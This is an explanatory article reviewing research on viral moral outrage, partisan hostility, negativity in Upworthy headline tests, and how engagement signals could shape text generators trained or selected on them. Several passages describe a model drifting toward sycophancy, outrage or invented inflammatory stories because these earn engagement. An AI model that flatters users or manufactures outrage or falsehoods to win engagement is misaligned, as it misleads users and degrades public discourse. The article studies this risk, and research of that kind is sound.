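# What research on viral outrage predicts for text generators rewarded on engagement

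## How engagement becomes a reward for feeds, writers and text generators

Engagement is users' measured response to content, including clicks, shares, comments, reactions, viewing time and return visits. Social media companies use it to decide which posts to show, and researchers use it to study what makes messages spread. Their best-known finding is that posts expressing moral outrage tend to spread further. Moral outrage is anger or disgust at a perceived moral violation, usually with a call to blame or punish someone. Other studies cover hostility toward opposing groups, negative headlines, and dares to copy a dangerous act.

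Companies have since begun to apply the same signals to language models, the systems behind chatbots and automatic copywriting. An engagement-rewarded generator is a language model that its developers train, or choose from several versions, based on the engagement its output receives or is likely to receive. The worry is that such a model will learn whatever earns engagement for human writers, including outrage. That outcome is uncertain, and how well research on people can predict it depends largely on what each signal records, how the signal reaches the model, and whether the research shows that wording causes engagement or only that the two are correlated.

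### What the signals record

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), ten platform practitioners and academics define engagement narrowly, as an action a user takes on an item. They distinguish it from retention, the user's choice to return to the platform. Developers reward language models on both, so the broad sense of "engagement" covers both.

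| Signal | What the log holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Click | The user opened the item | Whether the item was worth opening |
| Like, heart, thumbs up | The user tapped a symbol of approval | What the user approved of: the argument, the joke, the author |
| Share or repost | The user passed the item on | Whether to endorse it or to mock it |
| Comment or reply | The user wrote something | What the user wrote |
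| Viewing time | Seconds spent on the item | Whether interest, confusion or shock held the user there |
| Another message to a chatbot | The conversation went on | Whether the user was enjoying it or correcting a mistake |
| Return visit | The user came back, often the next day | Which message, if any, was the reason |
| Block, mute, report | The user objected | Everyone who disliked the item and scrolled on |

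Comments matter most for outrage, because a hundred people telling a writer that they are wrong produce the same count as a hundred people cheering. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) note that a user may reply to a post out of anger, or click only to learn more, so engagement is some evidence that the user values an item but doesn't prove it. To measure the strength of that evidence on Twitter, they assumed that nobody values a tweet they mark "See less often", then used the behaviour of millions of users to infer how strongly each other action indicates value. They found that a retweet was stronger evidence than a reply, and a reply stronger than a click.

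People can notice a gap between their stated preferences, meaning what they say they want to see, and what they engage with. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. These participants blamed feeds for ignoring their stated preferences in favour of engagement. The study screened out people who showed no gap, so it doesn't measure how common the gap is.

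### A feed, a writer and a model

A feed ranks posts that already exist. For each post, software predicts the probability that a particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(repost) + …

Cunningham and colleagues say this sum is typically the core of a ranking system, often with hundreds of other terms added. X describes its "For You" feed in the same way. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists 15 actions that the system predicts, including favourites, replies, dwell time, blocks and reports.

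What a feed promotes depends mostly on the weight it gives each kind of engagement. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* cites a reading of the code Twitter published in 2023 by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. In Allen's reading, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered for 75. Suppose a post has a 2% chance of a like, a 0.2% chance of a retweet and a 0.1% chance of a reply. Counting only those three terms, its score in retweets is 0.010 + 0.002 + 0.027 = 0.039. A second post that half as many people like, but twice as many reply to, scores 0.005 + 0.002 + 0.054 = 0.061, so it ranks higher whatever the replies say. The large weight on replies is hard to reconcile with the finding of Milli and colleagues that a reply is weaker evidence of value than a retweet, though part of that weight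 may only compensate for how seldom people reply. Such preferences are harder to read from the newer code. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann judges it less transparent than it first appears, because earlier versions showed some preferences openly and a trained model now makes the selection.

The same signals also serve as feedback to the person who posts. If an angry post draws ten times the usual likes, its writer may well try another. But people also post out of conviction, or hold back because a colleague might be reading.

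Developers train a language model by changing its weights, the internal numbers that determine which words it produces (not the weights in a feed's formula), in whatever direction raises the score. The model has no equivalent of the watching colleague unless developers add one or earlier training has left a habit with the same effect. A generator can also write a post more provocative than any in a feed's pool, whereas the feed can only promote posts that already exist.

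### Training on reward

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and drawing one according to those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then, usually, on examples of good answers. Reward training follows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are rated, and the model is updated to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

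Suppose a model drafts four posts about a new parking charge, and they score 2, 3, 3 and 8. A common training method compares each draft with the group's average, which here is 4. It strongly reinforces the fourth draft, which scored 4 points above average, and makes the other three less likely. The update contains no information about why the fourth draft scored 8, so if that draft was both funny and angry, both qualities become slightly more likely. Training separates the quality that keeps earning points from the one that was there by accident only over many prompts. If anger keeps earning points, the model can learn to write angry posts without anyone instructing it to.

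Training adjusts the model's weights to maximise the expected reward E[r(x, y)], where x is a prompt, y is the text the model generates in response, and r(x, y) is that text's score. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's distribution of text moves away from the one it started with.

Real users are too slow to score every draft. Developers therefore often build a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a text will score, and let it stand in for the audience. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) puts this in the terms of its field: the language model is the agent, and the reward model is the environment in which it acts. One standard recipe starts from pairs of texts of which one did better than the other. The developers fit a scoring function r so that

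P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point makes it 73%.

These stand-ins vary widely in how well they predict real behaviour. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward model that picked the better-performing of two unseen advertisements about 57% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Its developers still used it for training, and had to add a length penalty because the generator drifted toward longer text.

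Engagement with headlines has proved easier to predict. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, fitted an 8-billion-parameter model to clicks from headline tests at the news site Upworthy. It then picked the winner in 86.5% of 2,892 unseen pairs. When the researchers just asked the same model which headline it would click, it was right 53.7% of the time. Every pair had a statistically clear winner, which makes the task easier than a real editor's. The fitted model picked the best of all the headlines for an article, about four on average, 46% of the time.

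The model that Jung and An prompted but did not train on reader behaviour favoured headlines phrased as questions, although questions lowered clicks. A developer who uses an ordinary chatbot in place of readers may therefore reward a generator for something other than what real readers do. Training the simulated audience on real behaviour avoids this particular error. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) does this with logs from a Chinese-language platform. It trains a model to predict a user's reactions to the next item, including the wording of comments, from the user's history, and then uses that model as a source of reward.

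### Choosing between versions

Engagement can shape a model even if the model was never trained on it. Suppose a developer produces two versions of a chatbot while trying to improve its arithmetic, and one happens to flatter users more. The developer runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the two versions and compares the users' behavior. If flattery brings people back and the developer keeps the version with more return visits, the developer will keep the more flattering version, even though neither was trained on return visits.

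Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several things people can mean when they say a platform maximises a metric. The metric may be a term in the ranking formula. It may also be the test a new feature has to pass before launch, typically over one or two weeks, or a goal for a team or the whole company. A developer can therefore say truthfully that engagement is not part of its training reward and still be selecting for engagement at every launch.

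In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) optimised the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) of a mental-health chatbot called Ash, without changing the model's weights. In each of eight cycles, software agents analysed recent conversations and proposed new prompts. Up to three of these were tested against the current one on randomly chosen users for about 48 hours. The prompt with the largest gain in next-day return became the new standard if it passed checks for safety and for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests).

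Zhu and colleagues estimate that the eight cycles together raised next-day return by 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%, though only two of the cycles were convincing on their own. Compounding the measured gains gives 29.4%, which is too high. A version that wins a noisy test has usually had some luck, so its measured gain overstates its real one. The 13.2% estimate corrects for this.

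Selecting on return visits does not always push a prompt toward flattery, and the direction is hard to guess in advance. In the fourth cycle, a prompt that asked for brevity had an acceptable effect on return visits, but the sycophancy check ruled it out because 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt. In the next cycle, the winner was a change labelled "Honest over agreeable", which was one of the two convincing results.

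Selection is slower than reward training because each such test yields one choice among a few candidates, while reward training can score every draft. Developers often use both. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested a handful of versions of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and released the one that users preferred and returned to more often. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to train that model.

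### Public posts and private conversations

Nearly all the research on viral outrage concerns public messages. Posts, headlines and advertisements written by a text generator are public too. Many strangers see them, and some respond or share them with others. Findings about human posts therefore apply to them fairly directly.

A chatbot talks to one person, who also rates it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists the signals Meta tried for its chat characters: whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, reacted with a heart or a thumb up or down, or left written feedback. The list does not include sharing. Anger at a distant group might still keep a conversation going, and so might agreement with what the user already thinks, but retweet statistics don't measure either effect. The research on people is therefore an analogy for chatbots, and predictions about chatbots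 need their own evidence.

### Correlation and experiment

Moral-emotional words, such as "shame" and "evil", express both a moral judgment and an emotion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Brady and Van Bavel which found that a Twitter message was 12% more likely to be shared for each additional moral-emotional word. This correlation may have causes other than the words themselves. A post about a massacre contains such words because of its subject, and people may share it for the same reason. Accounts that post angry messages may have more devoted followers. Feeds also show some posts to many more people than others, partly based on predicted engagement.

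An experiment that changes only the wording rules out these explanations. In one of the tests that Jung and An used, Upworthy showed randomly assigned readers the same article and image under different headlines. The headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" drew clicks from 1.20% of readers, while one about why nobody was calling Batman crazy drew clicks from 0.27%. Apart from chance, only the wording can explain the difference. But the two headlines differ in several ways, so isolating the effect of one feature takes many such tests.

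If live users supply the reward, only experiments can predict what a generator will learn, because a change of wording that doesn't affect readers doesn't change the reward. But a reward model trained on ordinary platform logs can also reflect correlations that aren't causal. As Jung and An note, these logs mix the effect of a text with those of its creator, its period and the recommender that displayed it. If angry words merely accompany popular subjects in the logs, the reward model may score angry words higher, and the generator will learn to use them even if they have no effect on real readers.

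The question is which features that raise engagement for human writers a rewarded generator should come to produce. Answering it for any one feature means comparing the model's output on the same prompts before and after the reward and looking for an increase. An angry post from a rewarded model is not enough, because the model may have written angry posts already.

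## Moral outrage and hostility toward opposing groups

Researchers who study viral outrage have mostly counted certain words in tweets and checked whether tweets with more of them got more retweets. This method can handle hundreds of thousands of messages, but it measures outrage only indirectly, and a correlation between words and retweets doesn't show that the words caused the retweets. Both weaknesses have contributed to a long dispute over the field's best-known finding, that each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet is associated with about 20% more retweets.

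### Counting words and retweets

The number comes from *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), by Brady, Wills and colleagues. They analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They sorted the words in two existing dictionaries, one moral and one emotional, into three groups: 329 words that appeared only in the moral dictionary, such as "duty"; 819 that appeared only in the emotional one, such as "fear"; and 159 that appeared in both, such as "hate". The words in both are the moral-emotional words. The researchers also showed 50 people unlabelled sets of words from each group, and 76% picked the moral-emotional set as the best combination of morality and emotion.

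Software counted the words of each kind in every tweet. A regression then related those counts to the number of retweets:

log(expected retweets) = b₀ + b₁ · (moral words) + b₂ · (emotional words) + b₃ · (moral-emotional words) + controls

The regression controlled for other things that affect retweets, namely the author's follower count, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet carried a link, an image or a video. Fitting the regression means finding the values of b that make the observed retweet counts most probable. Because the left side is a logarithm, each additional moral-emotional word adds b₃ to it and so multiplies the expected number of retweets by e^b₃, which is called the incidence rate ratio. A ratio of 1 means no relationship, 1.20 means 20% more retweets for each additional word, and 0.87 means 13% fewer.

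Suppose that tweets with no moral-emotional words average 2 retweets, and that b₃ is 0.182, which makes the ratio 1.20. Similar tweets will average 2.4 retweets with one such word, 2.88 with two, and 3.46 with three. Because the increases compound, three words go with 73% more retweets rather than 60%.

These are averages over a very uneven distribution. Only 30% of the gun-control tweets got any retweets, so a typical tweet with an extra moral-emotional word still gets none. The simplest model for counts assumes that their variance equals their mean, but retweet counts vary far more than that, so Brady and colleagues used negative binomial regression instead.

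The ratios for the three topics were as follows. An asterisk marks a ratio that the researchers could not statistically distinguish from 1.

| | Gun control | Same-sex marriage | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tweets | 102,328 | 47,373 | 413,611 |
| Each moral-emotional word | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Each negative moral-emotional word | 1.19 | 0.87 | 1.31 |
| Each positive moral-emotional word | 1.09* | 1.92 | 1.03* |
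| Each purely moral word | 0.98* | 0.99* | 1.04 |
| Each purely emotional word | 1.00* | 1.15 | 1.08 |

The famous 20% is the average of the second row. That category also includes praise and solidarity, so the figure doesn't measure outrage. One of the sample tweets calls for a fair climate deal to fight hunger and doesn't blame anyone. When Brady and colleagues separated negative words from positive ones, the results depended on the topic. Words like "hate" were associated with more retweets on climate change but fewer on same-sex marriage, where most people tweeting at the time were celebrating. In an exploratory analysis, anger followed the same pattern, disgust had no significant effect, and sadness was associated with fewer retweets on all three topics. People seem to pass on the moral emotion their side already feels about a subject, which is often but not always anger.

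Most of this spread was among people who agreed with each other. The researchers estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed, then separately counted retweets from the author's own side and the other side. On gun control, the ratio for a moral-emotional word was 1.20 times as large on the author's own side as on the other. On climate change it was 1.34 times as large, and on same-sex marriage there was no clear difference. The gun-control result is marginal because its 95% interval starts at 1.00. The method also puts people barely left and barely right of centre on opposite sides, but leaving out the most moderate fifth of authors changed the results little.

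### The letters X, Y and Z

If moral-emotional words make tweets spread, they should do so in other political tweets too. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same dictionaries and the same kind of regression to six more collections. They then repeated the analysis with a predictor they had chosen for its absurdity, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appear in a tweet. These are the ratios before any controls for the author's followers and the like:

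| Collection | Number of tweets | Each moral-emotional word | Each X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 pandemic | 172,697 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| #MeToo movement | 151,035 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Mueller investigation | 39,068 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02* | 1.01 |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89* | 1.00* |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01* | 0.89 |

Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of the six collections, and with less sharing in the #MeToo collection. Two collections had the data needed for the original controls. With those controls, the effect disappeared for COVID-19 (1.01) and remained for the Mueller investigation (1.27).

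The letter counts were associated with more sharing in four collections, and in five of the six they predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words alone. The original model, which counts all three kinds of word, still predicted sharing better than the letters did in four. Length may explain part of the result, since longer tweets contain more letters of every kind. Whatever the explanation, if a feature with no plausible influence on readers can pass the test researchers used to identify moral contagion, then passing it is weak evidence that a feature influences readers. Burton and colleagues point out that epidemiologists have met the same problem, in which standard regressions can make acne, headaches and even height look contagious.

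Researchers can also analyze data like these in many ways. In a reaction-time study, a response ten times slower than average probably means the participant wasn't paying attention, so the researcher can discard it. Tweets with 100,000 retweets are what a study of virality is about, but a few of them can determine the result. Burton and colleagues therefore ran every combination of several defensible choices on their three largest collections, varying which controls they included and how many of the most-shared tweets they removed. Depending on the collection and the choices, they found a positive effect, a negative one or none. The median ratio was about 1.20 for COVID-19, 1.11 for the Mueller investigation and 0.98 for #MeToo.

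Counting dictionary words is also a seriously limited way to study hostility, because the method worked poorly on a collection of hate speech. A model built on the word lists was given pairs of tweets, one that human readers had judged to express a moral view and one that they had not. It picked out the moral tweet about 83% of the time for #MeToo tweets but 52% of the time for the hate speech, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

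The critique is a stronger challenge to the causal claim than to the correlation itself. The 2016 election collection contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it can't be used to compare viral tweets with ignored ones. The Brexit and Women's March collections are small, and their 95% intervals (0.72 to 1.13 and 0.77 to 1.38) include a modest positive effect. The #MeToo collection is the clear counterexample, because it is large and the relationship in it was negative.

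### Better estimates and the question of cause

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded with more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They preregistered their analysis, committing to it in advance, then repeated the 2017 study on 849,266 new messages and found a ratio of 1.15. Tech Policy Press reported in 2021, when the study was still a preprint, that the topics included Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings, the death of George Floyd and the controversy over masks. The researchers also combined all the available data, 4,821,006 messages from 27 studies by five laboratories, and got an average ratio of 1.12 (95% interval 1.06 to 1.19), which is the source of the 12% that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

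The correlation holds on average, but it is smaller than the first study suggested. At a ratio of 1.12, three moral-emotional words are associated with 40% more shares, compared with 73% at the original ratio. The interval is for the average across studies, so the result for a new topic can fall well outside it, as the #MeToo result did.

Brady and colleagues got a similar result when they identified moral-emotional content with a language model, GPT-3.5, instead of the dictionaries. In a study still in progress, *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a later model on the three original topics and Burton's six collections. Tweets with moral content got significantly more retweets in seven of the nine, the exceptions being the Women's March and same-sex marriage. In #MeToo the ratio was 1.92.

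This doesn't fully support the original claim. Cheng and colleagues measured moral framing in general while holding moral-emotional words constant, so a calm argument about fairness could count. They also report effects several times larger than dictionary-based estimates, but that comparison is unreliable. Their dictionary ratios for COVID-19, the Mueller investigation and #MeToo match Burton's figures for moral-emotional words, while those for gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change match Brady's figures for purely moral words. The language model was also only slightly more accurate than the dictionaries at identifying moral tweets. Its labels matched human judgments 72% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for two versions of the standard moral dictionary.

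More data and better measurement don't settle whether moral-emotional words cause people to share tweets. If the subjects that bring out these words are also the ones people want to share, all 27 studies could show the correlation even if nobody ever shared a tweet because of its wording. Pooling the studies would then give a precise estimate of the correlation, but not of the effect of wording. Preregistration doesn't solve this problem because, as Burton and colleagues had argued, it stops researchers from picking the analysis that gives the result they want but doesn't ensure that the analysis they choose is the right one.

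Experiments can separate the effect of a message's wording from the effect of its subject. Brady and Van Bavel (2025), in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, ran five preregistered experiments with 2,498 participants. Including moral-emotional expressions in a political message made people more inclined to share it on social media. This is good evidence that wording itself matters. But participants only reported what they would share, with nothing at stake and outside a real feed. The experiments therefore support the direction of the 12% correlation but don't show how much of it is causal.

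Strong partisans and people with extreme views were especially likely to share these messages, even after the researchers controlled for how strongly people felt about the issue. Other people saw those who shared moral-emotional messages as more committed to their own side, but also as less open-minded and less worthwhile for opponents to talk to. This damage to reputation does not affect a text generator rewarded on shares.

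### Attacks on the other side

Out-group hostility (negative language about a group the writer opposes) may attract more engagement than moral-emotional wording in general. *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (Yuan and Chang, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden in which each additional word referring to the out-group was associated with 67% more shares. If that figure compounds in the same way as a ratio for moral-emotional words, two out-group words would be associated with 2.8 times as many shares, compared with 1.25 times for two moral-emotional words at the pooled ratio of 1.12. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different collections of posts.

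An out-group word can be neutral, as when a Republican mentions "Democrats" only to report how that party voted. The 67% figure is also a correlation, so it is open to the same objection as the 20% figure. Posts that name the other party tend to be about conflicts between the parties, which people may share however the author words them.

Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress. Members got far more engagement when they attacked the other party than when they wrote about their legislative achievements. The gap is partly due to how dull posts about legislative achievements are, since posts about a local football team might also have got more engagement.

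The reward for moral-emotional wording can also differ between parties. PsyPost reports a study of political messages on Twitter in which such words gave conservatives a larger advantage than liberals in 2016. Brady and colleagues found a similar difference among Twitter users generally, but only on climate change, where moral-emotional words increased the spread of messages significantly more within conservative networks than within liberal ones.

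It isn't clear that an ordinary user gains as much engagement from an attack as a politician does. A politician's followers have mostly chosen to follow a partisan, and activists and journalists are ready to repeat what the politician writes. An ordinary user's followers may include relatives and workmates who are there for other reasons. However, *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that unverified users gained the most from emotional language and that verified and institutional accounts gained less. The study attributes this to norms of credibility, since readers want institutions to sound measured. That explanation doesn't fit members of Congress, whose followers expect partisanship. A text generator may write for either kind of account, so what it learns from engagement could depend on whose followers are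 responding.

### Outrage and false claims

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, McLoughlin and colleagues examined millions of social media posts and found that links from sources of misinformation provoked more outrage than links from reliable news. Outrage in turn made people more likely to share a link, and to do so without checking it (as described in Dolan, 2025, *Misinformation thrives on outrage, study finds*, and ScienceBlog's *How Digital Outrage Helps Misinformation Go Viral*).

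McLoughlin and colleagues measured readers' anger, which is different from the emotional wording of a post. A calmly written lie about a politician can enrage people without using moral-emotional words. The researchers also classified sources rather than individual claims, and an unreliable website sometimes publishes true stories.

Anger may spread false claims by changing how people decide what to share. Petrova (2026), in *Moral anger overrides credibility and accelerates the spread of misinformation online*, reports a study from the journal *Cognition and Emotion* that found that when people feel moral anger, they pay less attention to whether a source is credible, need less persuading to share, and decide faster.

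If an accurate post and an invented one each get 500 shares, a generator rewarded for shares receives the same reward for both. It can therefore invent the most infuriating version of a story, unless its developers score accuracy separately or earlier training has made it unlikely to fabricate.

### Comments, likes, views and shares on other platforms

Outside English-language Twitter, the most consistent finding is that condemnation and provocation are associated with more comments. Park, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, studied 397,897 YouTube videos that 7 Korean and 16 American news channels posted in 2024. Human raters labelled the moral emotion expressed in a sample of the titles and thumbnail images. The researchers trained a model on those labels and used it to estimate the probability that each video's title and thumbnail condemned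 someone. They then used the same type of regression as Brady to relate that probability to engagement, controlling for channel, video length, month and day of the week.

The ratios below compare a video that certainly condemns someone with one that certainly doesn't, so they are upper limits. Dividing the like and comment ratios by the view ratio gives a rough per-view ratio for each.

| | Korea | United States |
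|---|---|---|
| Views | 1.04 | 1.94 |
| Likes | 1.16 | 2.28 |
| Comments | 1.73 | 3.04 |
| Likes per view | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Comments per view | 1.66 | 1.57 |

Condemnation was associated with many more views in the United States but hardly any more in Korea, so the effect looks much stronger in the United States when measured by total engagement. In both countries, however, condemnation was associated with around 60% more comments per view. Praise and depictions of suffering were associated with fewer comments in both.

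Park and colleagues did not control for the videos' topics. In the American sample, the topics that scored highest for condemnation included Donald Trump's hush-money trial. In the Korean sample, they included the political crisis of President Yoon Suk Yeol's administration and a murder case. People may well have commented on those stories regardless of the thumbnail.

Japanese posts show a similar pattern for replies. In *From Detection to Characterization*, Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for rage bait in Japanese-language posts on X from October 2022 to June 2023. Rage bait is content made to provoke anger so that people respond to it. One of their examples, in translation, claims that people who call themselves neither right-wing nor left-wing are almost always right-wing. It contains no insult or angry word, so a search for such words would miss it. The researchers therefore had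 a language model judge whether each post in a sample seemed intended to anger readers and likely to succeed. They used its answers to train smaller models, which they ran on 17.4 million posts.

Relative to follower count, rage bait accumulated replies and quote posts (reposts with a comment added) faster than other posts did, from the first few hours to several days after posting. It accumulated reposts only slightly faster and likes at almost the same rate. Another model detected anger in 26.6% of replies to rage bait and 4.3% of replies to other posts. For quote posts, the figures were 35.5% and 6.4%.

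This suggests that the choice of reward signal matters a lot. A generator rewarded on replies would have gained more from writing these posts than one rewarded on likes, which would have gained little. The ranking formula can have the same effect. For example, the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a reply much more weight than a retweet.

The estimated share of rage bait depends on which posts the researchers counted. Their models flagged 6.4% of the 17.4 million posts as rage bait, but only 2.5% of a separate collection of posts that had received a reply or a quote. Identifying rage bait is also subjective. Two human raters agreed with each other on 78.5% of posts, and each agreed with the language model on about 75%.

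The way the researchers built their training set could also have exaggerated the link with engagement. To find enough rage bait, they searched posts that already had high engagement, and most of their examples came from that search, while many of the ordinary posts came from a random sample. The trained models may therefore have learned to recognise popular posts as well as provocative ones. That would not easily explain why replies grew faster and likes didn't. Subject matter might explain it, because the flagged posts were mostly about politics, vaccines, discrimination and personal conflict, while the others were more often about sport, games and daily life.

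Results for likes and views are less consistent than those for comments. Condemnation was associated with more likes on YouTube in both countries, but rage bait made almost no difference to likes on Japanese X. The pattern for views differs between Korea and the United States, and between platforms within one country. Yuan and Chang analysed about 2.0 million TikTok videos and 1.1 million Instagram posts from the 2024 US presidential election. On TikTok, the largest peaks in views per post came from videos about immigration and videos opposing abortion, although there were far more videos about the economy. On Instagram, content about the economy drew the most views per post and anti-abortion content the fewest.

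Yuan and Chang grouped posts by hashtag and compared the views for each topic. They didn't test whether more moral wording brought a post more views, so this result doesn't show that TikTok favours moral content and Instagram doesn't. Captions on Instagram contained more moral language than captions on TikTok, including in posts about the economy, some of which presented the regulation of cryptocurrency as government overreach. The measurement is also questionable. The dictionary they used, an extended version of the standard moral one, came joint last in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, where it identified the right kind of moral content in 26% of tweets. They could also score only the captions, not the pictures or the speech.

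Posts with more moral-emotional wording are shared more on average in the pooled studies, and rage bait on Japanese X got reposts slightly faster than other posts. The effect depends heavily on the topic. In the Chinese study of blame, *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals for an issue. The effect was weaker on questions of governance and could reverse once the researchers accounted for very active users. When blame was mixed, fear drove the sharing and moral-emotional wording could reduce it. Similarly, words like "hate" went with fewer retweets in the American tweets about same-sex marriage.

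## What randomized headline tests show

A headline test changes only an article's headline, which avoids the main weakness of the retweet studies. A text generator is often in the same position as a headline writer, because a developer assigns the product or article and leaves the wording to the generator.

### The Upworthy archive

Most of the public evidence comes from Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012 that repackaged videos and stories under headlines designed to spread on social media. In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released all 32,487 tests the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests covered 150,817 combinations of headline and image. The site displayed these combinations 538 million times and recorded 8.2 million clicks, a click rate of about 1.5%.

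Upworthy commonly asked its editors for 25 headlines per story and tested the most promising four or five. When a visitor opened a page, software randomly picked one version to display. The site ran one test at a time. Editors watched the counts, stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough, and usually published the winner. Stopping a test when one version is ahead tends to exaggerate that version's lead, which makes individual results unreliable but matters less for averages over thousands of tests.

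The randomization also failed between June 2013 and January 2014. A cache that handled heavy traffic seems to have served one version at a time, so different versions may have reached different people at different hours. A later correction by Matias and colleagues identified 7,004 tests at risk, or 22% of the total. According to the Upworthy Research Archive's *About the archive*, a check with the researchers behind six studies found that the fault had not materially affected any earlier result.

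### Negative words

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of the tests, with 53,699 headlines. They used standard word lists to count negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and positive ones, such as "love" and "beautiful". They then fitted a regression in which the chance of a click depended on the proportions of positive and negative words in the headline, its length and complexity, and how long Upworthy had been running. The regression also included a baseline for each story, because some stories interest people more than others.

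In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, or 1,390 clicks per 100,000 displays. One more positive word would lower that to about 1,376 clicks, and one more negative word would raise it to about 1,422, roughly one extra click per 3,000 displays.

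The effect is small but well established within this archive. According to LMU's *A new take on an old adage*, two research teams analysed the same data independently, got almost identical results, submitted them to the same journal in the same week and then merged their papers. The effect appeared at Upworthy even though the site marketed itself as a source of positive news.

Robertson and colleagues also looked at particular kinds of words. The table shows how much the odds of a click changed when a headline's score for each kind rose by one standard deviation.

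| Kind of word | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Negative words in general | +1.5% |
| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Anger | No clear effect |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Positive words in general | −0.8% |
| Joy | −0.9% |
| Moral words | −2.4% |

This differs from what the research on retweets would predict. Anger had no detectable effect on clicks and fear lowered them, though the researchers had predicted that both would raise them. Moral words lowered clicks by more than negative words in general raised them, and negative words raised clicks less in headlines that also contained moral words. In an exploratory analysis of blended emotions, however, headlines that scored higher for outrage got more clicks. That analysis is weaker evidence than the ones the researchers had planned in advance.

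Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click in private but share in public, where a message about an injustice shows friends which side the sharer is on. If that is right, rewarding a generator on clicks would encourage moralising less than rewarding it on shares would.

Language about groups seems to affect clicks. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines and found that negativity and words that bring a group identity to mind each increased clicks. The effects were additive, meaning that a headline with both gained no more than the sum of the two. This supports part of the correlational finding about out-group words on social media.

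Upworthy randomly assigned headlines to visitors, but writers chose the words in them. A writer who put "awful" in a headline may also have made it more vivid in other ways. A test therefore shows that the whole headline caused the extra clicks. To attribute them to the negative word, researchers have to assume that, among headlines for the same story, those with negative words don't regularly differ in other ways that affect clicks. The retweet studies require a much stronger assumption, because the posts they compare also differ in subject, author and audience.

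### From one pair of headlines to expected clicks

One of the tests that Robertson and colleagues reproduce was for a story about a girl and a set of cartoons. A headline that ended "But It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10%. Another, "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer", had a rate of 0.83%. If those rates are accurate, 100,000 displays of each would bring

100,000 × 0.0110 = 1,100 clicks and 100,000 × 0.0083 = 830 clicks.

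The first headline would bring 270 more clicks, or 33% more. If each negative word adds 2.3%, a headline would need about 12 more of them to produce the same gain, and it has room for only about 15 words. Both headlines are sad, so negativity can't explain much of the difference.

The difference may also be partly luck. The average headline in the study appeared about 3,800 times. With that many displays, these two headlines would get about 42 and 32 clicks. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 9, so a difference of 10 would give an editor only weak evidence that the first headline was better.

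The effect of a single negative word is far harder to detect. An editor comparing just two headlines would have to show each one more than a million times to reliably distinguish a click-through rate of 1.39% from one of 1.42%. Robertson and colleagues detected the difference by pooling thousands of tests. Reward training similarly pools evidence over many prompts, so even this small an advantage can shift what a generator writes.

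### Pronouns, length and simple writing

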